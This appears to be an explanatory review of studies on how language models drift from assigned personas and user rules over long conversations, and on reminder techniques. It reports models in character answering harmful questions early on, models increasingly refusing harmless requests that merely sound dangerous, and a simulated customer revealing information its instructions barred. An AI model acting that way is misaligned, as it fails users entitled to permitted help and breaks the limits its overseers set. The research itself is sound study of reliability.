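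Larger models kept their characters better. The researchers sorted the models into three sizes, with Gemini as the largest, and estimated that each step up reduced the loss on questions about the character's life by about 18 percentage points. Even Gemini still lost a significant amount. Choi and colleagues had found the smallest version of each model to be the most stable, but they mostly measured whether personality scores changed at all in models that had no persona. All seven models are from 2025 and well behind current ones.

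### The return to the baseline

Comparison with the baseline suggests that the models' replies came to resemble those of the default assistant, rather than getting worse in every respect. Besides the shift in personality scores, Luz de Araujo and colleagues examined wording, using a program that finds sets of words more typical of one group of texts than another. They applied it to answers given with and without a persona before any conversation. For Gemini, it picked out "Magnificent" and the pair "Gaston" and "fights" when the model played Gaston, and "As an AI" when it had no persona. As the conversations went on, the character's patterns became rarer and the default assistant's more common. After the full 102 rounds, the program found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the two groups (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%).

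By that measure more than half of the difference was still there, so the drift towards the default persona was only partial. Such drift may be hard to notice, because a Gaston who gives a clear and polite answer about kidney function looks like a chatbot that is working well.

The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the growing conversation dilutes the character description until the habits the model acquired in training outweigh it. Another possible explanation is that each reply that sounds a little less like Gaston becomes an example for the next. The data don't favour either explanation. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that over 100 turns of role play, a system that periodically refreshed its notes on the persona kept to it better than one with a fixed prompt. That result is compatible with both explanations.

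Models sometimes stay in character throughout a long story. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in simulated stories and scored their knowledge, relationships and traits throughout each story. With an explicit persona, average scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median change over a run was zero for every model. When the researchers removed the persona, the model at first inferred the character from the story so far, then moved away from it as the transcript grew. These results may differ from those of *Persistent Personas?* because every scene in a story gives the character something to do.

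### Why a recipe is harder on a character than an interview

A user who wants a recipe is asking for what the default assistant does best. The model can answer as Gaston, but then it has to stay in character while giving the recipe, and a plain recipe satisfies the request just as well. Each plain answer then stays in the context as an example of the model answering out of character. In an interview, the questions are about the character, so a good answer almost always shows it, and the transcript fills with examples of the character talking.

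*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, provides some independent evidence that such examples help. Models followed rules from early in the dialogue at least as well in long conversations as in short ones. The researchers had supplied the earlier assistant replies and checked that they followed the rules, and they think the models imitated those replies. When a model writes the earlier replies itself, they may not follow the rules.

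The two sets of user lines also differ in whom they address. The interview opens by welcoming the character by name and closes by thanking them by name. The list of real questions includes "Who made you?", "What data can you access?" and one about how well AI can judge its own success, which suit a chatbot better than an eighteenth-century vampire like Lestat. Part of the faster decline may therefore come from users treating the model as an AI, rather than from the tasks themselves. Asking Lestat by name for recipes and travel plans would help separate the two effects, but the study had no such condition.

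The differences between the two kinds of conversation remained when the researchers plotted the scores against the number of tokens instead of rounds, so longer answers do not explain them.

### What a character costs

Models followed instructions less well with a persona than without one. The most reliable evidence is from IFBench, which sets tasks with constraints that a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Models with a persona generally scored lower on it, but their scores changed little over the conversation and at most of the cut points did not differ significantly from the start. In long task conversations, the gap closed only because the models without a persona got worse.

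On general tasks, such as converting a decimal number to binary, the characters also started behind, and in the interviews they gradually caught up. The judge and the human barely agreed on this measure. They picked the same answer 58% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Often both answers were right or both were wrong, which left little to choose between them.

If the catching up is real, it happens because the model loses the character. A model told to tutor by asking questions might score higher on an accuracy test as it goes back to giving solutions. Anyone who monitors a deployed persona by the quality of its answers could therefore mistake the loss of the persona for an improvement.

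Newer models also follow constraints less reliably when given a role. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected requests in which real users had given the model a role, such as "as a data scientist". They ran each request with and without the role, added the same checkable constraints to both versions and continued for three to five turns. The role reduced the share of replies that met every constraint in all eight models, by 17 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 in GPT-5.4 and 30 in Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance fell more for constraints on the body of the reply than for those on its outer structure. Longer replies did not explain the drop.

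Assigning a role also raised scores for expert depth by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen models and by 8 in GPT-5.4, but not in Claude. In one example, the data scientist warned that the standard treatment for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, which the answer without a role had left out. The character therefore has drawbacks from the first reply, before any drift, and whether the benefits outweigh them depends on what the developer wants from it.

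Safety followed the same course, with one exception. At the start of a conversation, models in character answered more harmful questions than the baseline. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, was asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible. It answered when there was no earlier conversation and refused after 102 rounds of interview. Across all models and characters, refusals of harmful questions rose in both kinds of conversation until they reached or passed the baseline. The judge recognised refusals almost perfectly, so this trend is among the best supported in the study.

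The exception is harmless questions that sound dangerous. Models in character refused these more often than the baseline throughout, and they refused even more often as the interviews went on. Playing the witch Mary Sibley, Gemma at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but it refused after 102 rounds of interview. If the models had simply been returning to the baseline, such refusals would have become rarer, as they did in the task conversations. The interviews therefore seem to have made the models more cautious, an effect the researchers do not explain.

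### Rules from real users, over fifty rounds

A fictional character is a loose instruction, and two people can disagree about whether a reply sounds enough like Gaston. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested rules that are easier to judge. They extracted the rules from a million real chatbot conversations and kept 1,446 that passed three filters. Each rule had to make sense for most tasks, it had to be one that models usually break when nobody mentions it, and three judge models had to agree most of the time on whether a reply followed it. The second filter excluded rules such as answering in proper English. The remaining rules include talking in the third person, avoiding all pronouns and ending every answer with "Thank you for asking".

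SEQUOR uses simulated conversations. It takes 200 user profiles from an existing collection, Persona Hub, and has a model write a plan for each user's day and then 50 questions the user might ask that day. The personas therefore belong to the users, and the model under test plays a character only if a rule requires it. As in *Persistent Personas?*, the questions are fixed in advance and don't depend on the replies. A turn in SEQUOR is a message and its reply, which is the same as a round.

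All the rules came from the user. The first message contained a sentence such as "In all your responses, make sure to adhere to this rule", followed by the rule and the first question. SEQUOR therefore measures how long models keep following a user's standing request, and it is uncertain what the results imply about system prompts. In tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, moving an instruction into the system prompt made some models follow it more often and others less often, so those tests give no general answer.

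The researchers varied how the user gave the rules. In the simplest setup, the user gave one rule at the start and never mentioned it again. In others, the user gave three rules at once, added a rule every five or ten rounds up to a maximum of three, or replaced the old rule with a new one every five or ten rounds. The last setup mixed all of these at random points. A reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force at the time. The table shows how far the share of correct replies fell between the first round and the fiftieth, in percentage points.

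| How the rules arrived | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (best overall) | Gemma 3 4B (largest falls on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26 | 10.5 | 54.5 |
| Three rules at the start | 38 | 24 | 62 |
| Rule replaced every ten rounds | 23 | 11.5 | 44.5 |
| Rule added every ten rounds, up to three | 65 | 40 | 93.5 |
| Rules added or replaced at random points | 27 | 9 | 48 |

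In a quarter of replies on average, models stopped following even a single rule that nothing contradicted, though results varied widely between models. The paper's abstract gives drops of "more than" 11% for a single rule and 9% for the random mixture, which are close to the best model's results and much smaller than the averages. GLM-4.7-Flash had the smallest drop with a single rule, 4.5 points, but a small drop doesn't mean a model performed well. In the random mixture, only Gemini and the largest Qwen model stayed above 70% throughout.

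The 65-point fall when rules accumulate is partly arithmetic. The test starts with one rule and ends with three, and a model that follows each of three rules 80% of the time, independently of the others, follows all three only 51% of the time. But models also did worse when they got three rules one by one than when they got all three at once. They seem to have trouble combining a new rule with an old one, or else the older rules' influence has already weakened.

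Some of the decline with a single rule may have happened because the rule was no longer in the model's context. The rule was in the first message, and the software dropped the oldest messages when a conversation outgrew the context. Canaverde and colleagues report that some models did reach this limit. The most likely case is GPT-oss-120B, which lost 35.5 points and whose single-rule conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, with wide variation. Dropped messages can't explain the decline in the random mixture, where every active rule was at most 15 rounds old and the average fall was just as large. A developer's system prompt would normally be kept when older messages are dropped, which is another reason the single-rule figures may overstate the risk to it.

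The judge's mistakes probably matter less. GPT-oss-120B, which also served as the judge, was right in 93.6% of test cases. It wrongly failed 11.5% of the replies that followed their rule and passed fewer than 1% of those that broke it. True compliance was therefore probably somewhat higher than reported in every round, with a similar trend.

### An old rule and a new one

Each time the user replaced the rule, at rounds 11, 21, 31 and 41, compliance returned to about its first-round level. Even after forty rounds, models can evidently follow a new rule well, but they comply less with a rule they received some time ago.

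The IFBench results in *Persistent Personas?* point the same way. The constraint was part of each test question, so it was new however long the preceding conversation was, and accuracy was close to its starting level at most cut points. The character, which was set in the system prompt at the start, faded. The two studies' headline results can seem to conflict because they use "instruction following" for different things. *Persistent Personas?* tests whether a model obeys a new request after a long conversation, while the other study tests whether it still obeys an old one.

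After each replacement, however, compliance often fell faster than it had after the first round. By then the transcript contains ten or more replies that obeyed some other rule, and these may act as examples of the wrong behaviour. Dilution could also contribute, because a rule that arrives late starts with a smaller share of the context. Canaverde and colleagues don't test either explanation, but their result suggests that a new instruction may not last as long as the first one did.

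### Does a character last longer than a rule?

These two studies can't settle that question. They share four models, the two Gemma and two Qwen models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, but differ in almost everything else. The characters came from a system prompt and the rules from a user. A judge scored the characters from 1 to 5, while each rule was marked as kept or broken, so a slight loss of style lowers a character's score a little, but a single stray "and" reduces a rule's score to zero. Some of SEQUOR's rules also ask for characters, such as speaking like Shakespeare, answering like a psychiatrist or imitating a character from the video game *Danganronpa*. It reports results by model and by regime, with no separate figure for these rules.

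SEQUOR also does not establish that models return to their default behaviour. It kept only rules that models usually break when nobody mentions them, so a return to the default would produce the decline it found. But a model that had become careless would also break its rule more often, and SEQUOR does not measure how close the replies come to the default.

*SysBench* (2024) tested six types of system message instruction in 500 conversations of five turns each. According to the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), roles and formats were generally easier for models to keep to than rules about style or actions. Five turns are too few to show which types of instruction last.

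Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested characters and rules in the same way. A user set one standing instruction, and the researchers checked whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, still followed it at five points between the third and twelfth turns. The paper gives conflicting figures on which held better. Its main table shows roles and personas holding in 95.2% of cases and format rules in 85.5%, but its text gives 89.7% for personas and 91.4% for formats.

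The figures in the text are probably correct. Each of the seven models gave 25 pass-or-fail answers in each category, making 175 per category. The percentages in the text therefore correspond to 79 failures across the five categories, which matches the total that Zhu and Yuan report elsewhere. The table would imply about 92. If the text is correct, personas failed 18 times and formats 15 times, and a difference of three answers in 175 is no reason to think that either lasts longer.

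Zhu and Yuan's more useful finding is that models could usually still recall the instructions they had broken. After each failure, Zhu and Yuan asked the model in a copy of the conversation what its instruction was, and the answer was correct in 70 of 79 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the proportion of correct answers was similar in the other models. In a further test at 50 turns without Gemini, six models recalled a numerical rule in all 24 cases and followed it in 19. All five failures involved counting something within the reply, which models can get wrong even with the rule in plain view.

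A model may still be able to name its character after fifty rounds when its replies no longer sound like that character, so asking whether it remembers its instructions is a poor test of whether it is following them. In 71% of the persona failures in this study, the model dropped its persona after the user had written something emotionally charged, a trigger that neither recipes nor interviews would reveal.

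## Whether drift levels off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer calls

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's drift from its instructions levels off rather than growing for as long as the conversation lasts. The drift then fluctuates around a stable level, which reminders can lower. If so, a developer could estimate that level from a short test and decide whether it is acceptable. The paper's measurements show little growth over eight to ten turns, but they are weak evidence about longer conversations, such as those of fifty or a hundred rounds. The quantity measured could also stay flat while a model loses its goal.

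### A passage to rewrite and a customer to play

In the rewriting task, each conversation had eight turns, each made up of one user request and the model's rewrite of a passage. The system prompt required every rewrite to be exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words long. The user asked for changes that conflicted with these rules, starting with a slightly more conversational style on the second turn and a personal anecdote on the third, and pushed harder for similar changes after that.

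In a printed example with a limit of 130 words, Llama 3.1 8B exceeds the limit on turns 2 and 3 and meets it again after a reminder. The example is evidently an illustration, not a transcript, because the bullet points labelled as 170 words contain about 35, and a later bullet point mentions the reminder itself.

The other conversations came from tau-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents in online retail and air travel. Normally, a language model plays the customer, the agent handles the request with software tools, and the agent passes if the final database is correct (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). Dongre and colleagues tested the model playing the customer, known as a user simulator. It received a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and a profile of the customer's habits, which together amount to a persona instruction. One profile barred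 the customer from taking flights before 11 a.m. or giving a date of birth, but the simulator gave the date of birth later in the call.

Both set-ups tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B with and without reminders. The reminders came at turns 3 and 6 of the rewriting task and at turns 4 and 7 of the customer calls.

### Distance from GPT-4.1

To measure drift, Dongre and colleagues compared each model with a reference, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. At each turn they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions:

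*D*(*t*) = Σ *q*(*y*) · ln( *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) )

Here *q*(*y*) is the tested model's probability that the next token is *y*, *p*(*y*) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens could come next. If the tested model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and GPT-4.1 gives each 0.5, then *D* is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If both models gave the same probabilities, *D* would be 0. *D* has no upper limit, because a token with a high probability under the tested model may have a probability close to 0 under GPT-4.1.

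A judge model, OpenAI's o1, also rated the simulated customers' messages from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted the goal, the profile and the conversation.

### A pull towards a stable level

Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next with a recurrence:

*D*(*t*+1) = *D*(*t*) + *g*(*D*(*t*)) + *η*(*t*) − *δ*(*t*)

The function *g* is the systematic tendency to move away from the reference or back towards it, *η* is random noise of at most *ε* in either direction, and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. An equilibrium, *D*\*, is a value at which the expected change is zero.

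If *g*(*D*) = 6 − 0.5*D* and we ignore the noise, the equilibrium without reminders is 12, because 6 − 0.5 · 12 = 0. Divergence that starts at 4 rises to 8, 10, 11 and 11.5, with each increase half as large as the one before. If we then add a reminder with a strength of 2 on every turn, divergence falls from 12 to 10, 9 and 8.5 and approaches a new equilibrium of 8.

A single reminder has less effect. It lowers the divergence from 12 to 10, but the divergence then rises to 11 and 11.5 and soon returns to its old level. Two reminders in a conversation can therefore lower the equilibrium only if they keep affecting the output in later turns, which is possible because their text stays in the context.

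From the recurrence, Dongre and colleagues derive a limit on the distance from equilibrium:

|*D*(*t*) − *D*\*| ≤ *λ*ᵗ · |*D*(0) − *D*\*| + (*ε* − *δ̄*) / (1 − *λ*)

Here *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance that remains after each turn, and *δ̄* is the average strength of the reminders. According to the paper, reminders lower the equilibrium once *δ̄* exceeds *ε*, but the formula fails in that case. With *λ* = 0.5, *ε* = 1 and *δ̄* = 2, the last term is −2. The first term shrinks towards zero, so after a few turns the formula requires an absolute value to be smaller than a negative number.

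The mistake is measuring the distance from the old equilibrium after reminders have created a new one. If *D*\* is the new equilibrium, the last term becomes *ε*/(1 − *λ*), which is never negative. With a linear pull like the one in the example, a constant reminder lowers the equilibrium by *δ*/(1 − *λ*), whether or not the reminder is stronger than the noise.

Dongre and colleagues present the bound as an illustration, so the slip does little harm to their argument. More importantly, both versions assume *λ* is below 1, which already implies that drift levels off. The evidence that drift levels off therefore has to come from the measurements.

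### The estimated levels

To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change in divergence:

*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* · *D*(*t*) + noise

A negative slope *b* means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, which they interpret as a restoring force. They estimate the equilibrium as −*a*/*b*, the point where the line crosses zero.

| Model | Slope, no reminders | Level, no reminders | Slope, reminders | Level, reminders |
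|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Reminders lowered the estimate for the 8B model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it slightly for the 70B model, although the paper describes a consistent fall. The GPT-4.1 row compares the reference with itself, and its level of 1.8 seems inconsistent with the paper's statement elsewhere that this self-divergence stays below 0.05.

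These estimates seem to come from the rewriting task, where the reminders came at turns 3 and 6, although the paper's general description places them at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence in the customer calls was only 5.8 to 6.9. The rank correlations reported with the estimates are also consistent with seven pairs of neighbouring turns, the number in an eight-turn conversation.

In the customer calls, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. The judge's average score rose from 2.84 to 3.30 for Llama 8B, from 2.86 to 3.38 for Qwen and from 2.69 to 3.42 for Llama 70B. A second table, which lists a different Qwen model, has much higher judge scores, such as 4.1 rising to 4.6 for Llama 8B, and divergences less than a tenth as large. The scores rise with reminders in both tables, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

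### Why the slope is negative anyway

Suppose the divergence has no dynamics at all, and each turn's value is 15 plus a random error *e* that is independent of all the others. An unusually high value will probably be followed by a lower one, simply because most values are lower. The change between two turns is *e*(*t*+1) − *e*(*t*), so the expected slope is:

*b* = Cov( *e*(*t*+1) − *e*(*t*), *e*(*t*) ) / Var( *e*(*t*) ) = −1

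Nothing has pulled the divergence back. Four of the six slopes in the table are within 0.25 of −1.

The same problem arises in medicine when researchers compare measurements before and after treatment. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the change in a score is negatively correlated with its starting value even when the two measurements are unrelated. If both measurements also vary equally, the paper's formula gives a correlation of −0.71, so the starting value accounts for half the variance in the change. In the fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B without reminders, the line accounts for 49%. *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea* describes a similar problem in ecology, where measurement error in animal counts exaggerates the apparent effect of crowding on mortality.

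Short series add another bias. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, tested methods for estimating how strongly each value in a series depends on the one before it, and all performed poorly with ten points. They also cite an earlier simulation with six points in which the true dependence was 0.9 and a common method underestimated it by 0.73 on average. With an error that large, a series that returns to its mean very slowly can appear to return almost at once. Krone and colleagues cite standard advice to use at least 50 points.

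Even a steady rise can produce a negative slope if the noise is large enough. The noise around the fitted line for Llama 70B without reminders had a standard deviation of 4.3. With independent noise of that size, a true increase of one unit per turn would give an expected slope of about −0.8 over seven pairs, and −*a*/*b* would still give a finite "equilibrium" for a series that keeps rising. Dongre and colleagues report that their confidence intervals for the slope exclude zero, but this doesn't show that drift levels off, because the expected slope from noise alone is −1.

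The slope of −2.44 for Llama 8B with reminders is too steep for the fitted process to settle at 17.6. A conversation one unit above 17.6 would be 1.44 units below it on the next turn and 2.1 above it on the turn after that, and the swings would keep growing. Still, 17.6 may fairly describe the average divergence in those eight turns.

If drift levelled off, divergence would rise and then stay at its new level. In the customer calls, Dongre and colleagues report that divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns and sometimes fell. A series that is flat from the first turn could be noise around a constant, so it is not evidence that drift was growing or that it grew and later stopped.

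For the rewriting task, the paper also plots running averages, which flatten out as they do with most data. By turn 8, a new value makes up only one eighth of the average. The paper also reports that all the models adapted at turn 8, when the conflicting requests had become irreconcilable. Turn 8 was the last turn measured, so this change is a poor basis for predicting later turns.

### Distance from a model and distance from a goal

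Two models can both pursue a goal perfectly and still word their messages differently, so some of the measured divergence between Llama or Qwen and GPT-4.1 would exist at any conversation length. A few improbable tokens may also account for much of the divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that cannot exceed 1, averaged only 0.21 to 0.25 in the customer calls.

The reference model, GPT-4.1, can also drift. Both models continue the same conversation, so if earlier lapses in it cause GPT-4.1 to drift too, the distance between the two models could stay the same or shrink while both move away from the goal. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 is an imperfect reference and that a different one could give different estimates.

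The judge serves as a second check, but it isn't independent, because its prompt includes GPT-4.1's reply as the "ideal reference". A third measure, semantic similarity to the reference, fell slightly for two of the three models when reminders were added, even though their judge scores rose. In the rewriting task, a program could count the bullet points and words on every turn. The number of rules broken on each turn would be better evidence of whether the models still follow the original instruction than the estimated equilibria, which are all measured in KL divergence.

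### How a task can hold behaviour in place

Even so, customer calls probably drift less than open-ended talk, because the goal keeps reappearing in the recent text. A customer who wants to exchange a keyboard has to keep mentioning it, and the agent's questions about the order bring the conversation back to it. In the human conversations analysed in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), users repeated 38.8% of their subgoals on average, and a third of their messages only repeated information they had already given. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also found that coding conversations generally stayed stable while those about philosophy and therapy drifted most.

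This protection probably doesn't extend to every part of an instruction. A rule against giving a date of birth leaves no trace in the conversation until the agent asks for it. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated customer should try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but asks for Friday when Monday isn't available. A measure of whether the customer pursues the main goal could easily miss this error, because the customer is still trying to make the booking.

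### Evidence from 2026

The closest support for levelling off comes from *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), which tested whether a run of similar verdicts affects the next one. Twelve models judged code, forum comments or meals after between 5 and 50 earlier exchanges in which most answers were "yes" or most were "no". The history moved their answers towards the majority verdict by about five percentage points, and 50 exchanges had no more effect than 5. Temkit connects this to the equilibrium account. But the experiment fixed the proportion of "yes" and "no" answers, whereas in a generation loop each lapse can increase the proportion of lapses in the history. *ContextEcho* (2026) also found drift early in long coding sessions, followed by a mild decline.

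Other studies found clear increases. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with a care assistant for older adults, averaging about ten assistant turns each. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of replies that strayed from the assistant's role or procedure rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. In four of the other five session types, drift was also low at the start and highest in the later middle. These conversations were about as long as those of Dongre and colleagues, so drift does not always stay flat at that length.

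*IHBench* (2026) tests how voice agents recover from interruptions. In 24 of 26 configurations, the agents did worse at their tasks later in a conversation. The odds of success fell by about 3% per turn on average and by about 5% for open models. The curves were fitted with a constant rate of decline, so they could not show a plateau. In the 102-round interviews by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the fictional characters became significantly worse only in the final rounds. A test of eight or ten turns would have missed this decline.

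A stable rate of mistakes can also do growing damage. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had models edit a document and then reverse the edit, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into categories and merging it again. A perfect model would restore the original each time. Two models' scores for similarity to the original fell more slowly as the edits accumulated, but still fell between 50 and 100 edits. GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% after 20 edits, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100. GPT-4.1, the reference model in *Drift No More?*, scored 49.3%, 39.3% and 33.3% at the same points.

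Each edit ran in a fresh session, so a long conversation can't have weakened the instructions. The damage accumulated because each edited document became the next input, and a mistake in one version usually remained in the next. Most of the damage came from occasional large failures that each lowered the score by at least ten points. A model could therefore follow its instructions as well on the hundredth edit as on the first and still leave the document worse each time.

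## Reminders compared in 1,200 conversations with a simulated student

When a persona fades during a conversation, the simplest remedy is to remind the model of it. Dongre and colleagues did this at fixed turns, which left open what a reminder should contain and whether better timing would help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) examined both questions in 1,200 conversations with recent models. Every kind of message tested slowed the drift, but none stopped it. A correction that named the behaviour the model had dropped worked best by a wide margin, though the study's measure of success favours such a correction.

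### A student who stops seeming distracted

The models played a student telling a friend about the school day. The persona instruction gave the student symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), such as losing focus, misplacing things and interrupting people. Its strong and moderate versions differed only in frequency words such as "often" and "sometimes". Researchers use simulated students to try out tutoring software and teacher training, and a trial is of little use if the student's attention problems disappear halfway through. Leins and colleagues left out milder personas because earlier work had found little drift in them, so the results may not apply to personas that drift little.

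Four models played the student: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. DeepSeek also played the friend in every conversation, with instructions to ask short follow-up questions, tell no stories of its own and keep to lectures, group work and homework. Each conversation lasted 28 turns of one message each, 14 of them from the student.

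At every fourth turn, a checkpoint, all four models acted as judges. They read the latest four turns, without seeing the persona instruction, and rated the student from 0 to 3 on each of 18 symptoms from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, a psychological questionnaire that has a form for observers. The total could range from 0 to 54, and the researchers averaged the judges' ratings.

With no reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first checkpoint to 7.6 at the seventh. It fell fastest at the start but was still falling at turn 28, so these conversations had not reached the kind of stable level that Dongre and colleagues describe.

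### Three messages and two schedules

The first kind of message, a reinjection, repeated the whole persona instruction word for word. The second was a short, fixed reminder. It began "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt" and asked the model to continue "in a way that naturally reflects these characteristics".

The third was a targeted correction written by another model (again DeepSeek), which served as a monitor. The monitor received the persona instruction, the last four turns and a table comparing each symptom's current score with its score at the first checkpoint. It then wrote two to four sentences of advice for the student's next reply. For example, if the student no longer seemed restless, the advice might be to mention fidgeting through the lecture that the friend had just asked about.

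Reinjections and short reminders followed one of two schedules. On the fixed schedule, the software sent a message after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. On the other, it could send one after any checkpoint from 2 to 6, but only if the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from that conversation's first score. Targeted corrections used only this second schedule. With a control group that received none of these messages, there were six conditions of 200 conversations each.

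| Message | Sent | First score | Last score | Change per checkpoint | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | |
| Short reminder | on a fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder | after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Reinjection | on a fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Reinjection | after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
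| Targeted correction | after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

The last two columns describe the conversation from the second checkpoint onwards, since no message could affect the scores before then. With targeted corrections, the score fell by 0.32 points per checkpoint instead of 2.39, and the reduction is:

1 − 0.32 / 2.39 = 0.87

Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with corrections and by 19.9 without any messages, which is 61% less, so the corrections didn't preserve 87% of the persona. The five steps after the first correction account for only 1.6 of the 7.7 points, at 0.32 each, so most of the loss came earlier. A developer who wants to keep a persona of this kind should probably intervene before turn 8.

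Reinjection slowed the decline slightly more than the short reminder did, by 0.28 points per checkpoint. This difference was statistically significant across all conversations but not for the strong or moderate persona alone, although the estimates for each were about the same size. For the moderate persona, the short reminder's advantage over no message was also not significant. Leins and colleagues suggest that a general reminder may be enough to restore a vivid persona but too vague to restore a subtle one, but they did not test this.

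The ranking makes sense if the models mainly have trouble applying the persona rather than remembering it. Zhu and Yuan found that models could usually still state the instruction they had just broken. Pointing a model back to its system prompt would then help little, and repeating the text nearby would help somewhat more. The targeted correction also specifies what the persona would do next, so the model doesn't have to work that out.

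### Why detecting drift gave no overall advantage

Messages triggered by detected drift were not clearly more effective than messages sent at arbitrary moments, although one would expect a message to help more when the persona has just slipped. Scores declined 0.11 points per checkpoint more slowly with detection, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 points in favour of detection to 0.08 against it.

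The main reason is probably that the trigger was so sensitive that it sent a message at nearly every opportunity. The control group's slope accounts for about 12 of the 20 points it lost, so it must have lost roughly eight between the first two checkpoints, nearly twice the trigger's threshold. Most conversations therefore qualified for a message almost at once, and they kept qualifying because neither reinjections nor short reminders brought the score back to where it started. The typical conversation triggered all five possible messages with short reminders and four with reinjections.

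Detection did better than the fixed schedule at the fourth and sixth checkpoints. Those were the only two where the fixed schedule had sent no reminders since the previous rating, so detection's extra reminders are a simpler explanation than good timing.

Leins and colleagues also point out that a trigger of this kind can act only after drift has occurred, while a scheduled reminder can come before it. A stricter threshold might have achieved the same stability with fewer messages, but the study tested only one threshold for each persona. The median of three messages in conversations with targeted corrections isn't evidence of better timing either, because a correction that works keeps the score near its target and so prevents the next trigger.

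### How briefly a reminder works

The fixed schedule sent a message in every second interval between ratings, so intervals with and without a message can be compared. When the messages were reinjections, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals with a message and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one. When they were short reminders, it fell by 0.6 and 4.8 points, respectively.

Part of this contrast arises because the intervals without a message include the first one, when scores in every group dropped steeply. If the reinjection group lost about eight points in that interval, as the control group seems to have done, it would still have lost nearly four points in each of its other two intervals without a message.

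A comparison with the control group at the same checkpoint avoids that problem. Scores with scheduled reinjections were significantly higher than the control group's at checkpoints 3, 5 and 7, which each came just after a message, but not at checkpoints 4 and 6. Each rating covers two of the student's replies, and the message was present for only the first. By the third and fourth replies after a message, scores no longer differed clearly between students that had received the full persona again and those that had received nothing.

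The schedule also inflates the last scores in the table, because the final rating came right after a message. In separate runs, Leins and colleagues sent five messages instead of three. At the sixth checkpoint, the two extra messages raised the average by 4.6 points for reinjections and 3.4 for short reminders. At the seventh, which came right after a message in both schedules, the gains were only 0.3 and 1.2.

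These figures suggest that the model's own examples do not strongly affect its later replies. The student's reply stayed in the transcript after the reminder was gone, so each reminder left at least one reply that should have been more in character. One such reply was apparently not enough to keep the next few in character, though the weaker replies around it may have offset its effect.

The software inserted each message for a single reply and then removed it, and the friend never saw it. The study therefore doesn't test the more common arrangement, where reminders accumulate in the context. An old reminder might keep working in that case, or the model might start to ignore a sentence it has seen repeatedly. The software also sent the messages in the user's role with the word "System:" in front, and models trained to rank their instructions might follow a genuine system message more closely.

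### What the ADHD score can miss

The monitor received the same 18 symptom scores that the study later used to measure its success. It could identify which symptoms had become rarer, so the student only had to show those symptoms to the judges. Some of the advantage may therefore reflect better scores on this questionnaire rather than a more convincing student. A fair test would score the conversations on a measure the monitor had not received. The correction also differed from the other messages by drawing on the recent conversation, ratings and a second model's writing. The study can't separate the effects of these differences, and it has no group that received corrections on a fixed schedule.

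All four judges were also models under test, and DeepSeek served as student, friend, judge and monitor. The judges agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1 for their averaged score. But the four models may associate ADHD with the same behavior, and no humans rated the conversations. A judge's bias toward its own style is less of a concern, because each model played the student equally often in all six conditions.

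The target also has a weakness, because it was the score at each conversation's first checkpoint. If the student overdid the symptoms in the first few replies, later corrections would push it back towards that exaggeration. The study therefore measures how stable the persona is without showing whether it is accurate.

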